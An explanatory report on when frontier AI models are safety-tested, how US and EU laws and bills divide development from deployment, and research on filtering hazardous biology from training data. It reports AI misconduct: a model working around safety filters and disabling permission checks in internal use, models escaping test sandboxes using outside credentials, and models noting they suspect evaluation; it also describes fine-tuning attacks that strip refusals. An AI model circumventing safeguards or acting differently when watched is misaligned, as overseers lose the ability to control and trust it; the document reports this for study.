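# Safety Testing Confined to the Training of Frontier AI Models: What It Covers and What It Misses

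## The stages of a frontier model's life and when it is tested

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. It can write prose, program, answer graduate-level science questions and, with suitable software, carry out tasks on a computer. A handful of companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, build these models, and lawmakers have begun to impose safety duties on the companies. Several laws define the models by the computation used to train them, with a threshold of 10^26 operations.

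Some rules and proposals, called training-stage rules, impose those duties only while a company is building the model. Lifecycle rules keep the duties in force after release. "Building" can be read strictly, as ending when training stops, or broadly, as ending at release (also called deployment), when the developer makes the model available to people outside the company. Much of the most thorough testing happens between the end of training and release.

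### From raw data to withdrawal

Suppose a company sets out to build a model called Larch. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, divides the process into six stages: data curation, pretraining, post-training, system integration, deployment, and monitoring with updates. In practice the stages overlap, and different developers sometimes carry them out. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) instead lists at least 15 steps and groups them into five phases. Two of those steps are for evaluation, but none of the phases is. Because the boundaries between stages are conventions, a legislator who ties a duty to one of them has to define it.

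Larch starts as a mass of text, images and code, much of it from the internet. In data curation, which the company fully controls, staff remove duplicates, filter out harmful material and decide how much weight each source gets. No model exists yet to test, though someone could inspect the data. Curation can target a specific danger. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, report that OpenAI cut several biology datasets by about half when it built gpt-oss, a model it planned to let anyone download.

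In pretraining, the company runs the data through the model for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The training program repeatedly adjusts the weights, the numbers that determine how the model turns input into output. The company holds the weights even if it rents the chips, so it can save and test a snapshot at any point. But a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) may be uninformative before fine-tuning, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers. If scores on cheap automated tests depart sharply from the pattern of earlier models, the company can investigate and tighten security for the rest of the run.

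Developers next fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples. Reinforcement learning, a related method, rewards the model for good outputs and penalises bad ones. Developers typically alternate between training and tests until the model meets their specification, so much of the testing happens during training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes snapshots from various points in training, and a "helpful-only" version without any safeguards. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from this stage, known as post-training, and from inference compute, the computing power used to run a model. Earlier gains came largely from bigger models and more pretraining.

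Once training is over, Larch stops changing and the company can evaluate it properly. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it tends to behave. The Frontier Model Forum estimates that automated comparisons with older models take days. Harder assessments, which check whether a model supplies a skill that would-be attackers lack, can take up to a couple of weeks, or longer if the first findings look worrying. Outside testers often take part at this stage, on the company's terms. The UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested the model behind Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Testers may receive a different version from the one the public gets. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Fable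 and Mythos 5.2* that METR had an early version that was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released.

Meanwhile the company's own staff may already be using Larch to write code or run experiments. Internal use often begins before release, and sometimes no release follows. Outsiders know little about this internal use. The company can test the model beforehand, as Anthropic did when it assessed Claude Mythos Preview's alignment (how far its conduct matches its developer's intentions) before deploying it internally. It can also monitor the model's work once it is in use. Anthropic did this with Mythos 5.1 and caught rare cases, fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored, in which the model worked around safety filters or launched helper programs with permission checks switched off.

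For release, the company builds Larch into a system with a chat window, filters that block dangerous requests, and perhaps a scaffold, which is software around a model that gives it tools, memory or a way to act in steps. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built around models such as GPT-5. The company can then release Larch in two ways. It can keep the weights on servers it controls and let customers send requests through an interface, which allows it to watch how people use the model, change the filters and refuse service. The alternative is an open-weight release, where anyone can download Larch, run it and change it. The company cannot recall those copies or see what people do with them, and people can remove the safeguards more easily. Release can also be gradual. The Frontier Model Forum describes limited early deployments, for instance to trusted partners or with low caps on use, while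 in-house testing continues.

After release, more people can test Larch, but most of them have less access to it. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes who typically has what access. Company staff can examine the weights and the training process, trusted auditors get partial access, and regulators get partial or full access. Independent researchers and ordinary users can usually only send inputs and look at outputs, but they often encounter behaviour that did not appear in controlled tests.

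Larch also keeps changing. The company fine-tunes it, connects it to new databases and adjusts its filters. If an audit finds a fault, the company has to fix it quickly, which rules out full retraining. Customers fine-tune the model for their own trade or connect it to their own tools, and if the weights are open, anyone can do this without the company's permission. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues argue in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) that this reuse blurs the line between a model's producer and its user, and that existing standards give little guidance on where to draw it.

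The last stage is withdrawal. A company can switch off access to a model it serves through an interface, permanently or temporarily, but it has no comparable way to withdraw weights that people have already downloaded. CNA reported in *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* that the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June 2026. Access stopped on June 12 and returned on July 1, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*.

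### Capability, behaviour and safeguards

A capability test measures the most a model can do. It might check whether the model could guide a novice through making a known pathogen or break into a network unaided. Testers want the highest possible score, so they may fine-tune the model, give it tools and test it without its safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on safety evaluations places these tests after the model has learned to follow instructions and before the developer adds guardrails, because models typically perform best at that point.

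A behaviour test measures what a model tends to do when it has several options. Anthropic ran Mythos 5.2 through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), and the model could solve most of them only by escaping. Help Net Security reports that it used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. However, Mythos 5.2 also stated more often than earlier Claude models that it suspected it was being evaluated, which Anthropic concedes makes its behaviour in ordinary use harder to predict.

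A safeguard test measures whether a model's protections hold when someone tries to get around them, mostly through clever wording. The Frontier Model Forum recommends repeating the test if the developer changes the data mix or the protections, fine-tunes the model again, adds a tool, or builds the model into a larger system.

A test of a model's safeguards can be mistaken for a test of its capability. The released version of gpt-oss scored zero on one biology test because it refused to answer, so the score reflected a safeguard and didn't measure capability. After Wallace and colleagues trained away the refusals and added biology training, the model beat the human experts' baseline on the same test.

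The two Claude 5.1 models also show this distinction. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable is open to everyone and has filters that block risky biology and cybersecurity tasks, while Mythos has looser filters and is available only to vetted users. Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to synthesise a known weapon, and that finding covers both. Anthropic also reports that it found no critical-severity jailbreak (a way of getting a model past its protections), but that finding applies only to Fable.

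### When, under what conditions, and for how long

A limit such as "before release" conflates three separate questions: when the developer runs a test, which later conditions the test is meant to represent, and how long the developer's duty lasts. A rule can require early testing without restricting which later conditions the tests represent.

OpenAI's work on gpt-oss is the clearest example. Developers of recent open-weight models had estimated harm from how often their models refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues consider this inadequate because it tests only the released version, which a determined attacker will fine-tune. Before release, they therefore fine-tuned the model themselves, as an attacker might if they had technical skill, specialist data and a seven-figure dollar computing budget but couldn't build such a model from scratch. They started from a near-final snapshot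 and rewarded it for complying with unsafe prompts, which brought refusals close to 0% and left its general ability intact. They then trained it in biology, using a web browser and specialist data, and in cybersecurity, using hacking exercises.

The biology version scored one point higher than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on one in-house test and lower on the others. OpenAI had already placed o3 below the "High" risk level in its own safety framework, and the comparison contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss. OpenAI could imitate an attacker only as well as its methods at the time allowed. The team also did not give rival open models the same treatment, so its comparison understates what an attacker could get out of them. Outside reviewers, including METR (2025), examined the method, but METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. OpenAI says it asked for a review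 rather than a replication because the fine-tuning took so many resources.

Some developers write this sort of foresight into standing policy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's promise to account for the tools and scaffolds an attacker might use when it prepares the version it tests. But the company says only that it "typically" repeats evaluations as a model nears or completes training, and the reviewers scored it 0% for evaluation frequency. A company could also do the reverse, testing every year after release but reusing an old, narrow set of questions.

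Safety engineers have written safety cases since 1965, when the British nuclear industry formally adopted the idea. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI researchers have borrowed the term but tied it mainly to the decision to deploy, whereas engineers maintain a safety case from the start of development until decommissioning. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because of careful decisions throughout its design, and that test flights are one step among many. If they are right, a test just before release comes too late to shape a model's design and cannot deal with what happens once the model is in use.

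*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) puts more weight on the moment of release. It describes a "release gate" at which a regulator could authorise a model or send it back for more tests, more safeguards or more fine-tuning. Evaluations could also take place during training to find threats earlier.

### The strict and broad readings

Larch's stages fall inside or outside a training-stage rule as follows.

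| Stage | Who controls the model | Strict reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data curation | Developer | Covered | Covered |
| Pretraining | Developer | Covered | Covered |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Developer | Covered | Covered |
| Evaluation after training | Developer, with invited testers | Not covered | Covered |
| Internal use before release | Developer | Only while training continues | Covered |
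| Use after release | Developer (interface) or anyone with a copy (open weights) | Not covered | Not covered |
| Developer's updates | Developer | Depends on the rule | Depends on the rule |
| Changes by others | Customers or downloaders | Not covered | Not covered |
| Withdrawal | Developer; nobody for open weights | Not covered | Not covered |

Updates are harder to classify. If the company resumes training, a legislator could treat this as a new period of building, and the duties would start again. Changing a filter or adding a tool leaves the weights unchanged, so it probably would not count as training. Release also needs a definition, since outside testers and trusted partners may have Larch well before the public does. A model kept in-house permanently never reaches the end point of the broad reading, so the duties would seem to last as long as the company keeps it there.

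Even the strict reading allows demanding capability tests. Wallace and colleagues ran their simulated attack on a near-final snapshot, and a company could do the same during training. Safeguards are harder to test in that period because filters outside the weights, like those that separate Fable from Mythos, may not exist until the company assembles the product. A duty that ended with training could expire before anyone could test them.

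## How laws and bills separate development from deployment

Members of Congress have had to define release to settle whether the federal government or the states may regulate AI, a question that has little to do with when testing should stop. One proposal gives the federal government authority over building models and leaves most of what happens afterwards to the states. Lawyers call the displacement of state law by federal law preemption. A company's safety duties continue past the line such a proposal draws between "development" and "deployment", though a reader could easily assume they end there.

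### Section 121 of the Great American AI Act

In June 2026, U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Section 121 would stop states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". The draft defines development as what a developer does with a model, or directs others to do, before deploying it. This includes setting training objectives, training the model, fine-tuning it, making any other substantial change to its weights, and evaluating it before release to decide whether it meets safety or capability thresholds.

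This matches the broad reading of "building". For Larch, the imaginary model from the previous section, development would run until the company made it available. A state could not pass an AI law ordering the company to run a particular biology test before then. The draft's examples don't include data curation, but the list is open-ended, and developers choose training data before deployment.

States could still regulate what happens on or after deployment, including how companies offer and use products built on a model. The June draft also preserves laws of general applicability, which don't single out AI, and common-law remedies such as product liability claims. The preemption would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the Senate rejected a much wider version in July 2025, when it voted 99 to 1 to strip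 a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

Anyone who fine-tunes an existing model becomes the developer of the fine-tuned version, so a hospital that fine-tuned Larch on its own records would begin a new period of development. But if the original Larch had already been deployed, the exemption for post-deployment activities might also cover the hospital's work. Section 121 has no rule for this overlap.

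Section 121 also defines "deploy" differently from the rest of the draft. Elsewhere, a developer deploys a frontier model by making it available to a third party, and sharing it with outside testers doesn't count. Section 121 requires only that the developer make the model available for use, and doesn't mention third parties or testers. A state could therefore argue that the company had deployed Larch as soon as its own engineers started working with it, which would open internal use to state law.

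The federal duties are in sections 111 and 112, and they continue after release. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The draft uses that term for risks, such as a model helping to build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control, that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Every six months, a federally licensed independent auditor would check the developer's compliance and judge whether its precautions were adequate. The auditor would also have to report if a capability that emerged later overturned an earlier favourable finding. Developers would have to report safety incidents, and publish a new risk report when they substantially modified a model.

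These duties would also lapse after three years, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) points out. Each section has its own expiry clause, so a later Congress could renew the preemption and let the federal duties expire. Frontier development would then have no specific safety rules at the state or federal level.

### The dispute over "specifically regulating"

Lawyers disagree about how much state law section 121 would displace. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Charlie Bullock (2026) calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but thinks its preemption would make it harmful on balance.

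Bullock starts from the phrase "specifically regulating", which no existing preemption statute uses. The phrase is narrower than "relating to", which would cover any state law with some connection to AI, but broader than "expressly regulates", the wording of the federal anti-spam law, which covers only laws whose text explicitly mentions the preempted subject. Bullock therefore expects judges to look at what a law does, whatever its wording.

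In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court held that federal law preempted a California ban on selling meat from certain pigs. Federal law barred states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate, and the sales ban worked as a command to slaughterhouses. Otherwise, a state could have imposed any rule on slaughterhouses by banning the sale of meat produced in violation of it. By the same reasoning, a state could not get around section 121 by banning the release of models trained in a way it disliked. Bullock concludes that courts would probably find a law preempted if it functions mainly to regulate development, or if a company could realistically obey it only by changing its development practices. Bullock admits that the preemption clauses in the earlier cases were broader, and the word "specifically" gives a judge a reason to distinguish them.

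Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, replies in *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* that Bullock keeps writing "AI development" where the draft has "AI model development". The draft defines a model as a set of weights, which excludes the systems built around a model, such as chatbots and programs that screen job applicants. A few companies build frontier models, but hundreds of thousands of AI systems, and probably millions, appear every year. State laws often use "developer" for someone who builds a system, so much of what a state calls development would count as deployment under section 121.

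The correction affects some of Bullock's examples. Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly preempt Colorado's SB 189, a law on automated decisions about individuals, but most developers it covers don't train models. Bullock and Chilson also disagree about TRAIGA, a Texas law that bans developing AI systems for purposes such as producing child sexual abuse material. Chilson notes that Texas cannot seek civil penalties over a system that nobody has deployed.

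The missing word doesn't defeat Bullock's main argument, though. That argument concerns laws about systems that a company can obey only by changing the model's weights, so it works even with the word "model". Chilson doubts that such a law would "specifically" regulate model development, but treats the question as open. The stronger part of the reply is the practical point that very few state laws can be obeyed only by changing the weights.

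#### A chatbot law

Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act applies to whoever makes a chatbot available to the public. It requires disclosures, a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, safety measures for minors, and account and privacy tools. Bullock lists it among the laws that the draft might or might not preempt, because companies may be able to comply with such laws only by training or fine-tuning their models.

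Chilson answers that the operator can meet all these duties without changing the model's weights. It can add age-aware settings, give the model standing instructions, filter its output, or direct a user in crisis to help. Many operators couldn't retrain the model because another company built it. The Idaho law also protects a model's developer from liability when someone else's chatbot breaks the rules.

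If Chilson is right about the engineering, the Idaho law passes both Bullock's test and his own. DLA Piper likewise expects laws on companion bots and commercial chatbots to survive. A stricter law might not survive if, for example, it required that the model itself never encourage self-harm, with or without filters. A company could comply only by training the model differently, and the Future of Privacy Forum identifies requirements of this sort as the hard cases. The outcome would depend on how far an operator can correct a model from outside, a technical question that a court would have to answer for each law.

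#### California's training-data law

AB 2013 looks like an easier case, because all sides expect section 121 to displace at least part of it. Since January 2026, the law has required developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data, including its sources, whether it contains copyrighted or personal material, and how they cleaned or processed it. Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly preempt the law, and Chilson concedes that parts of it arguably regulate model development. In *Frequently Asked Questions*, Trahan's office lists AB 2013 as a law the draft would preempt, along with part of SB 942, a California law on watermarking AI-generated media. The office objects that AB 2013 has no size threshold, so start-ups and open-source developers have to comply alongside the largest companies.

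However, neither writer's test clearly gives this answer. AB 2013 refers to AI "systems" and "services", which points towards deployment under Chilson's test. The summary is also due when the developer makes the system available to Californians. The difficulty under Bullock's test is that a company doesn't have to train its model differently, only keep records and publish a summary of them.

California could therefore argue that AB 2013 regulates something that happens upon deployment, which section 121 allows. An opponent would reply that the summary is entirely about training, and that otherwise a state could demand any report on development by making it due on release day. The opponent's argument is probably stronger, because California's SB 53, a safety law for frontier models, also requires reports at release, and the draft's sponsors clearly intend to replace that law with a federal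 one. But to accept this argument, a court would have to rely on the draft's purpose as well as its wording.

Bullock is more worried about future laws, because models will keep improving between 2027 and 2029 and states would be unable to respond with new rules on development. Bullock would accept a narrower exchange, in which the federal government takes over transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risks and displaces only the state laws that serve the same purpose.

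### The FRONTIER Act takes three functions from the states

Obernolte introduced something close to that exchange in July 2026, with Trahan as a cosponsor. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which has the number H.R. 9925 according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, no longer divides state from federal authority at the moment of deployment. Section 9 instead lists three functions on which states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers:

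- disclosure of how a developer manages catastrophic risks, of its test results on them, and of related facts about a model's training or capabilities
- audits and verification of that work by third parties
- reports to government about safety and security incidents.

The list departs from the old boundary between development and deployment in two ways. Incident reporting includes events after release, such as loss of control over a deployed model, which the June draft's exemption would seem to leave to the states. A state could also regulate some parts of model development again, provided the rule had nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

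Read literally, section 9 might leave the states even more than that. A law that ordered developers to filter dangerous biology out of their training data would not be a disclosure, audit or reporting rule. A company fighting such a law would point to the section's exception that preserves state power over the use and deployment of AI systems, as long as the state imposes no substantive obligations on developers concerning "model development, training, evaluation, or release". The sponsors may have meant this as a general ban, but they wrote it as a condition on that one exception.

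The word "new" is also ambiguous, since it might exclude existing laws. But the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office names three existing laws, SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, as examples of what the clause is meant to cover. Unlike section 121, section 9 has no expiry date.

The two texts would treat the same state laws quite differently. The table's probable results for the FRONTIER Act are based on the wording of section 9, which no court has interpreted.

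| State law | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315 (frontier safety) | Displaced, at least for duties before release | Displaced where they cover the three functions |
| AB 2013 (training-data summaries) | Probably displaced | Probably survives, because it isn't about catastrophic risk |
| SB 942 (watermarking) | Partly displaced, according to Trahan's office | Probably survives |
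| TRAIGA's bans on building abusive systems | Disputed | Probably survive |
| Idaho's chatbot law | Probably survives | Survives for minors, and probably for adults |
| Laws of general applicability | Survive | Survive |

The FRONTIER Act would also impose federal duties throughout a model's life. A large developer would have to register to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model. The largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would need an independent assessment of both internal use and release at least every six months. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend its development, deployment or internal use. The order would also cover fine-tuned versions by default.

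### SB 1047 and the EU's AI Act

Both bills leave open which later conditions an early test should represent. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, answered this question directly. It would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training, the developer would have needed cybersecurity protections, a way to shut the model down, and a written safety protocol. The protections had to guard against "unsafe post-training modifications", and the protocol had to explain how the developer's tests assessed the risks from such modifications.

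SB 1047 covered more than fine-tuned versions of a model. It extended to other derivatives, including copies with modifications "unrelated to fine-tuning" and copies combined with other software. Fine-tuning with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have created a new covered model. A developer would thus have had to consider, before release, what others could turn its model into, as OpenAI later did voluntarily when it attacked gpt-oss. The bill's duties began before training and continued after release, with yearly reviews, outside audits and incident reports. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill took no account of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. In effect, he objected that it attached its duties to the model, with too little regard for deployment.

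The EU's AI Act of 2024 doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a company places a model on the EU market or puts it into service. However, developers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", can have obligations before release. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class once its training has used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will, and it can learn this during training.

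In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission took the view that a model's lifecycle begins with the main pretraining run and includes all later development by the same provider, before or after release. Providers have to evaluate these models, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Act's preamble describes the work on risk as continuous, with monitoring after release, and the Act sets no end date for it. A company that modifies someone else's model may become a provider itself if the change is large enough.

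Release is therefore a condition for regulation under EU law. A company that intends to sell Larch in Europe has to begin its risk work during training, but the Act was not designed for models that stay inside the laboratory.

### Has anyone proposed a training-only rule?

No law in force in the United States or the EU appears to confine safety testing to a model's training, and none of the federal bills and frameworks discussed here would do so. The strict training-stage rule is hypothetical for now, and the broad version has no clear example among binding laws either.

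Laws that address data curation mostly require developers to document it. AB 2013 requires a developer to disclose whether it cleaned or modified its datasets and why. The EU Act goes further, requiring providers of general-purpose models to record details that include their "curation methodologies" and, separately, to publish a summary of their training content. The EU's voluntary code of practice lists filtering training data as one example of a safety measure. None of these rules requires frontier developers to remove a particular kind of dangerous material.

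A voluntary federal programme comes closest to the broad reading. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, an executive order of June 2026 set up a framework under which some frontier developers can share models with the government before public release, for tests of national security and cybersecurity risks. The framework concentrates on the period before release, but it includes finished models as well as models in training. The accord that AI company leaders signed with President Trump in September is also voluntary. According to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), it largely concerns measures such as safety assessments by internal and external auditors.

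Senators discussed a stronger bill that autumn. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report on talks between Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Developers would owe a duty of care, meaning they would have to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in court. The bill would also override state AI laws. The negotiators were still arguing over who should run the tests.

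This plan might have come close to a broad training-stage rule, because a design duty and a veto over release would both operate mainly before the public gets a model. But a duty of care could easily continue after release, as it does for makers of other products. The senators had published no text by mid-September, so nobody can tell which the plan would have done. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by the end of that month and that it was unclear whether the senators would introduce a bill before the November election.

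Following the election, Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules* argues that Congress is now far less likely to preempt state laws, because most Democratic proposals treat federal rules as a minimum that states may exceed. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* reports that Cruz still hopes the parties can agree on catastrophic risk. Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, has published a framework that combines independent audits before release with mandatory incident reporting. Trahan has drafted a bill that would make developers liable when their systems cause certain kinds of harm and would leave state law in place.

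## What data curation can remove from a model

Removing dangerous material from the training data is the earliest control a developer has, though none of the laws described above requires it. Skipping this step is hard to make up for later. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers struggle to remove knowledge once a model has absorbed it.

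### How a filter works

Nobody can read hundreds of millions of documents, so developers filter them in stages, starting with the one that needs the least computation. The best-documented filter is described in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a project of the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute. The researchers wanted a model that knew little of the biology useful for making weapons.

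The team first defined that category, using a definition from WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. WMDP's makers had also collected 24,453 scientific papers on the hazardous topics and 66,360 on general biology.

The team next screened the training data with a keyword search, which took little compute. A language model extracted 6,178 technical terms from about 15,000 of the hazardous papers, and a program then searched for documents containing at least two of these terms. About 92% of the 410 million documents contained fewer than two, and the team kept them without further checks.

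A small language model, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, estimated how likely each flagged document was to be hazardous. The team removed documents that scored above a cut-off and replaced them with other text, so that every model would train on the same amount. In a stricter version, the team skipped this classifier and removed every document the term list had flagged. The team then trained models from scratch on the filtered and unfiltered data and tested them on the hazardous topics and on general knowledge. Even the version of the filter that used the most compute added less than 1% to the compute needed for training.

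That last test can only be run on a trained model, which affects the timing of a rule. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer may discover only at the end of a long training run that its filter failed, and may then have to start again.

### Missed documents and needless removals

A filter makes a false negative when it keeps a hazardous document and a false positive when it removes a harmless one. The term list in *Deep Ignorance* flagged 98% of the hazardous test documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous.

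If a collection contains 1,000 hazardous documents, then at those rates the list flags 982 of them and misses 18, and it also flags about 1,250 harmless documents. As an invented example, suppose a classifier then checks the flagged documents and clears 1,000 of the harmless ones, but also 50 hazardous ones.

| Filter | Hazardous documents removed | Hazardous documents kept (false negatives) | Harmless documents removed (false positives) |
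|---|---|---|---|
| Term list alone | 982 | 18 | 1,250 |
| Term list, then classifier | 932 | 68 | 250 |

The classifier keeps a lot of useful biology that the term list would remove, but it also lets through almost four times as much hazardous text. The term list is probably less precise on real web data than on the test set, because hazardous documents are much rarer on the web. It removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents, while the classifier removed 0.9% when set to remove only those it rated more likely hazardous than not.

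Rathi and Radford (2026) studied these labelling errors in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Even a small increase in errors made their filter much weaker. A developer can compensate by removing more text, though this makes the model somewhat worse at everything else.

They also tried removing single tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of whole documents. An article about indoor farming with one sentence on salmonella would then lose only the medical words. After token removal, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters (weights), predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents instead, it did as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth of the computing power.

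### What the filtered models no longer knew

The *Deep Ignorance* models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. Before testing them, O'Brien and colleagues revised the WMDP biology questions, because picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original set, where chance is 25%. They removed every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a harder format, in which the model rated each possible answer without seeing the others.

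| Model | Hazardous biology, multiple choice | Hazardous biology, answers rated separately | General knowledge (average of four tests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Term list only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Classifier added late in training | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing in the harder format. They still scored somewhat above chance on multiple choice, which may be partly because they used shortcuts to spot the right option. Their general knowledge barely changed.

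The team then simulated an attack by fine-tuning the filtered models on the hazardous papers, including papers used to write WMDP's questions. The models still resisted after 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens, the longest attack the team ran. That is more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the best safeguards added after training withstood. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text also quickly undid those safeguards, but it taught the filtered models no hazardous biology.

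This is still a modest attack in absolute terms, taking about 17 hours on two chips, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that a few thousand more steps would cost very little. They expect the attacker's main difficulty to be getting good data, since WMDP's papers and questions cost more than $200,000 to produce.

Filtering did not help when the prompt contained the missing information. The team wrote 1,000 new questions and gave the models a paper abstract containing the answer to each, and the filtered models did well. Circuit breaking, a technique that scrambles a trained model's internal processing of chosen topics, largely prevented models from using the abstracts this way. But no defence, alone or combined with others, withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. The team adds that a person who can already find the right paper may gain little from the model.

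### Weaker effects and cheaper attacks

Anthropic reported a smaller effect in the same month. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. They call this a 33% reduction because the model lost 2.9 of the 8.7 points it had scored above the 25% expected from guessing. Scores on general knowledge, code and prose did not drop significantly.

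The team's choice of filter shows why developers have to test the trained model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model, was the best at recognising hazardous documents that the team had generated for the purpose. But when the team added it as a second check on real training data, the resulting model scored slightly higher on the hazardous questions than one trained with no filter. The generated documents may have been too unlike real web pages.

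Chen and colleagues did not study fine-tuning, and later results on it are less encouraging than those of *Deep Ignorance*. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models trained on protein sequences instead of text. The models became worse at predicting the properties of viral proteins but remained about as good on other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost performance, and cost about $80 even for the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters. In *DETER* (2026), a language model of about a billion parameters, trained without medical text, caught up with an unfiltered one after training on 100,000 tokens of medical articles, roughly the length of a novel.

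Some of the disagreement probably comes from differences in measurement. *DETER* measured how well a model predicts medical text, which can improve as the model picks up vocabulary and style, while O'Brien and colleagues asked factual questions. The protein result is harder to explain away, though it concerns a different kind of model. The attacker in that study already had the right data, so the result fits the view that filtering protects best when the missing material is hard to get. Developers should be careful about relying on filtering, because some have cited it as a reason they can safely release a model's weights, according to the AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026).

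### No demonstration at frontier scale

None of these experiments used a model close to frontier scale. Training one *Deep Ignorance* model took about 3 × 10^22 operations, roughly 1/3,000 of the legal threshold of 10^26. Anthropic described its model only as medium-sized.

Evidence from smaller models is mixed on whether filtering will keep working as models grow. Rathi and Radford found that filtering set larger models back further, and Maiwald and colleagues found the same for strict filters. But Rathi and Radford caution that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip through. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) finds that withholding the data for a skill only delays it, by a predictable amount, because progress on everything else makes up for the missing examples. The skill also becomes easier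 to add back as models improve. If these findings hold at larger scales, a filter that was adequate for one generation of models may be too weak for the next.

The closest thing to a test of data curation on a frontier model is OpenAI's gpt-oss, for which the company halved several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared it with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without that reduction. After they trained both models to stop refusing, gpt-oss was about as good at biology as its general ability would predict. Halving the data apparently made little difference, perhaps because the remaining half taught the same facts. OpenAI also filtered its data for hazardous biosecurity text, and this comparison does not isolate the filter's effect.

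Frontier companies may have better evidence that they haven't published. Stella Biderman, who had the original idea for *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that the large companies could certainly do this work but are too secretive for outsiders to know whether they do. Casper and colleagues complain that companies often publish model descriptions without disclosing how much data they filtered. California's AB 2013 doesn't require developers to show that their data cleaning worked.

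### Training text about AI

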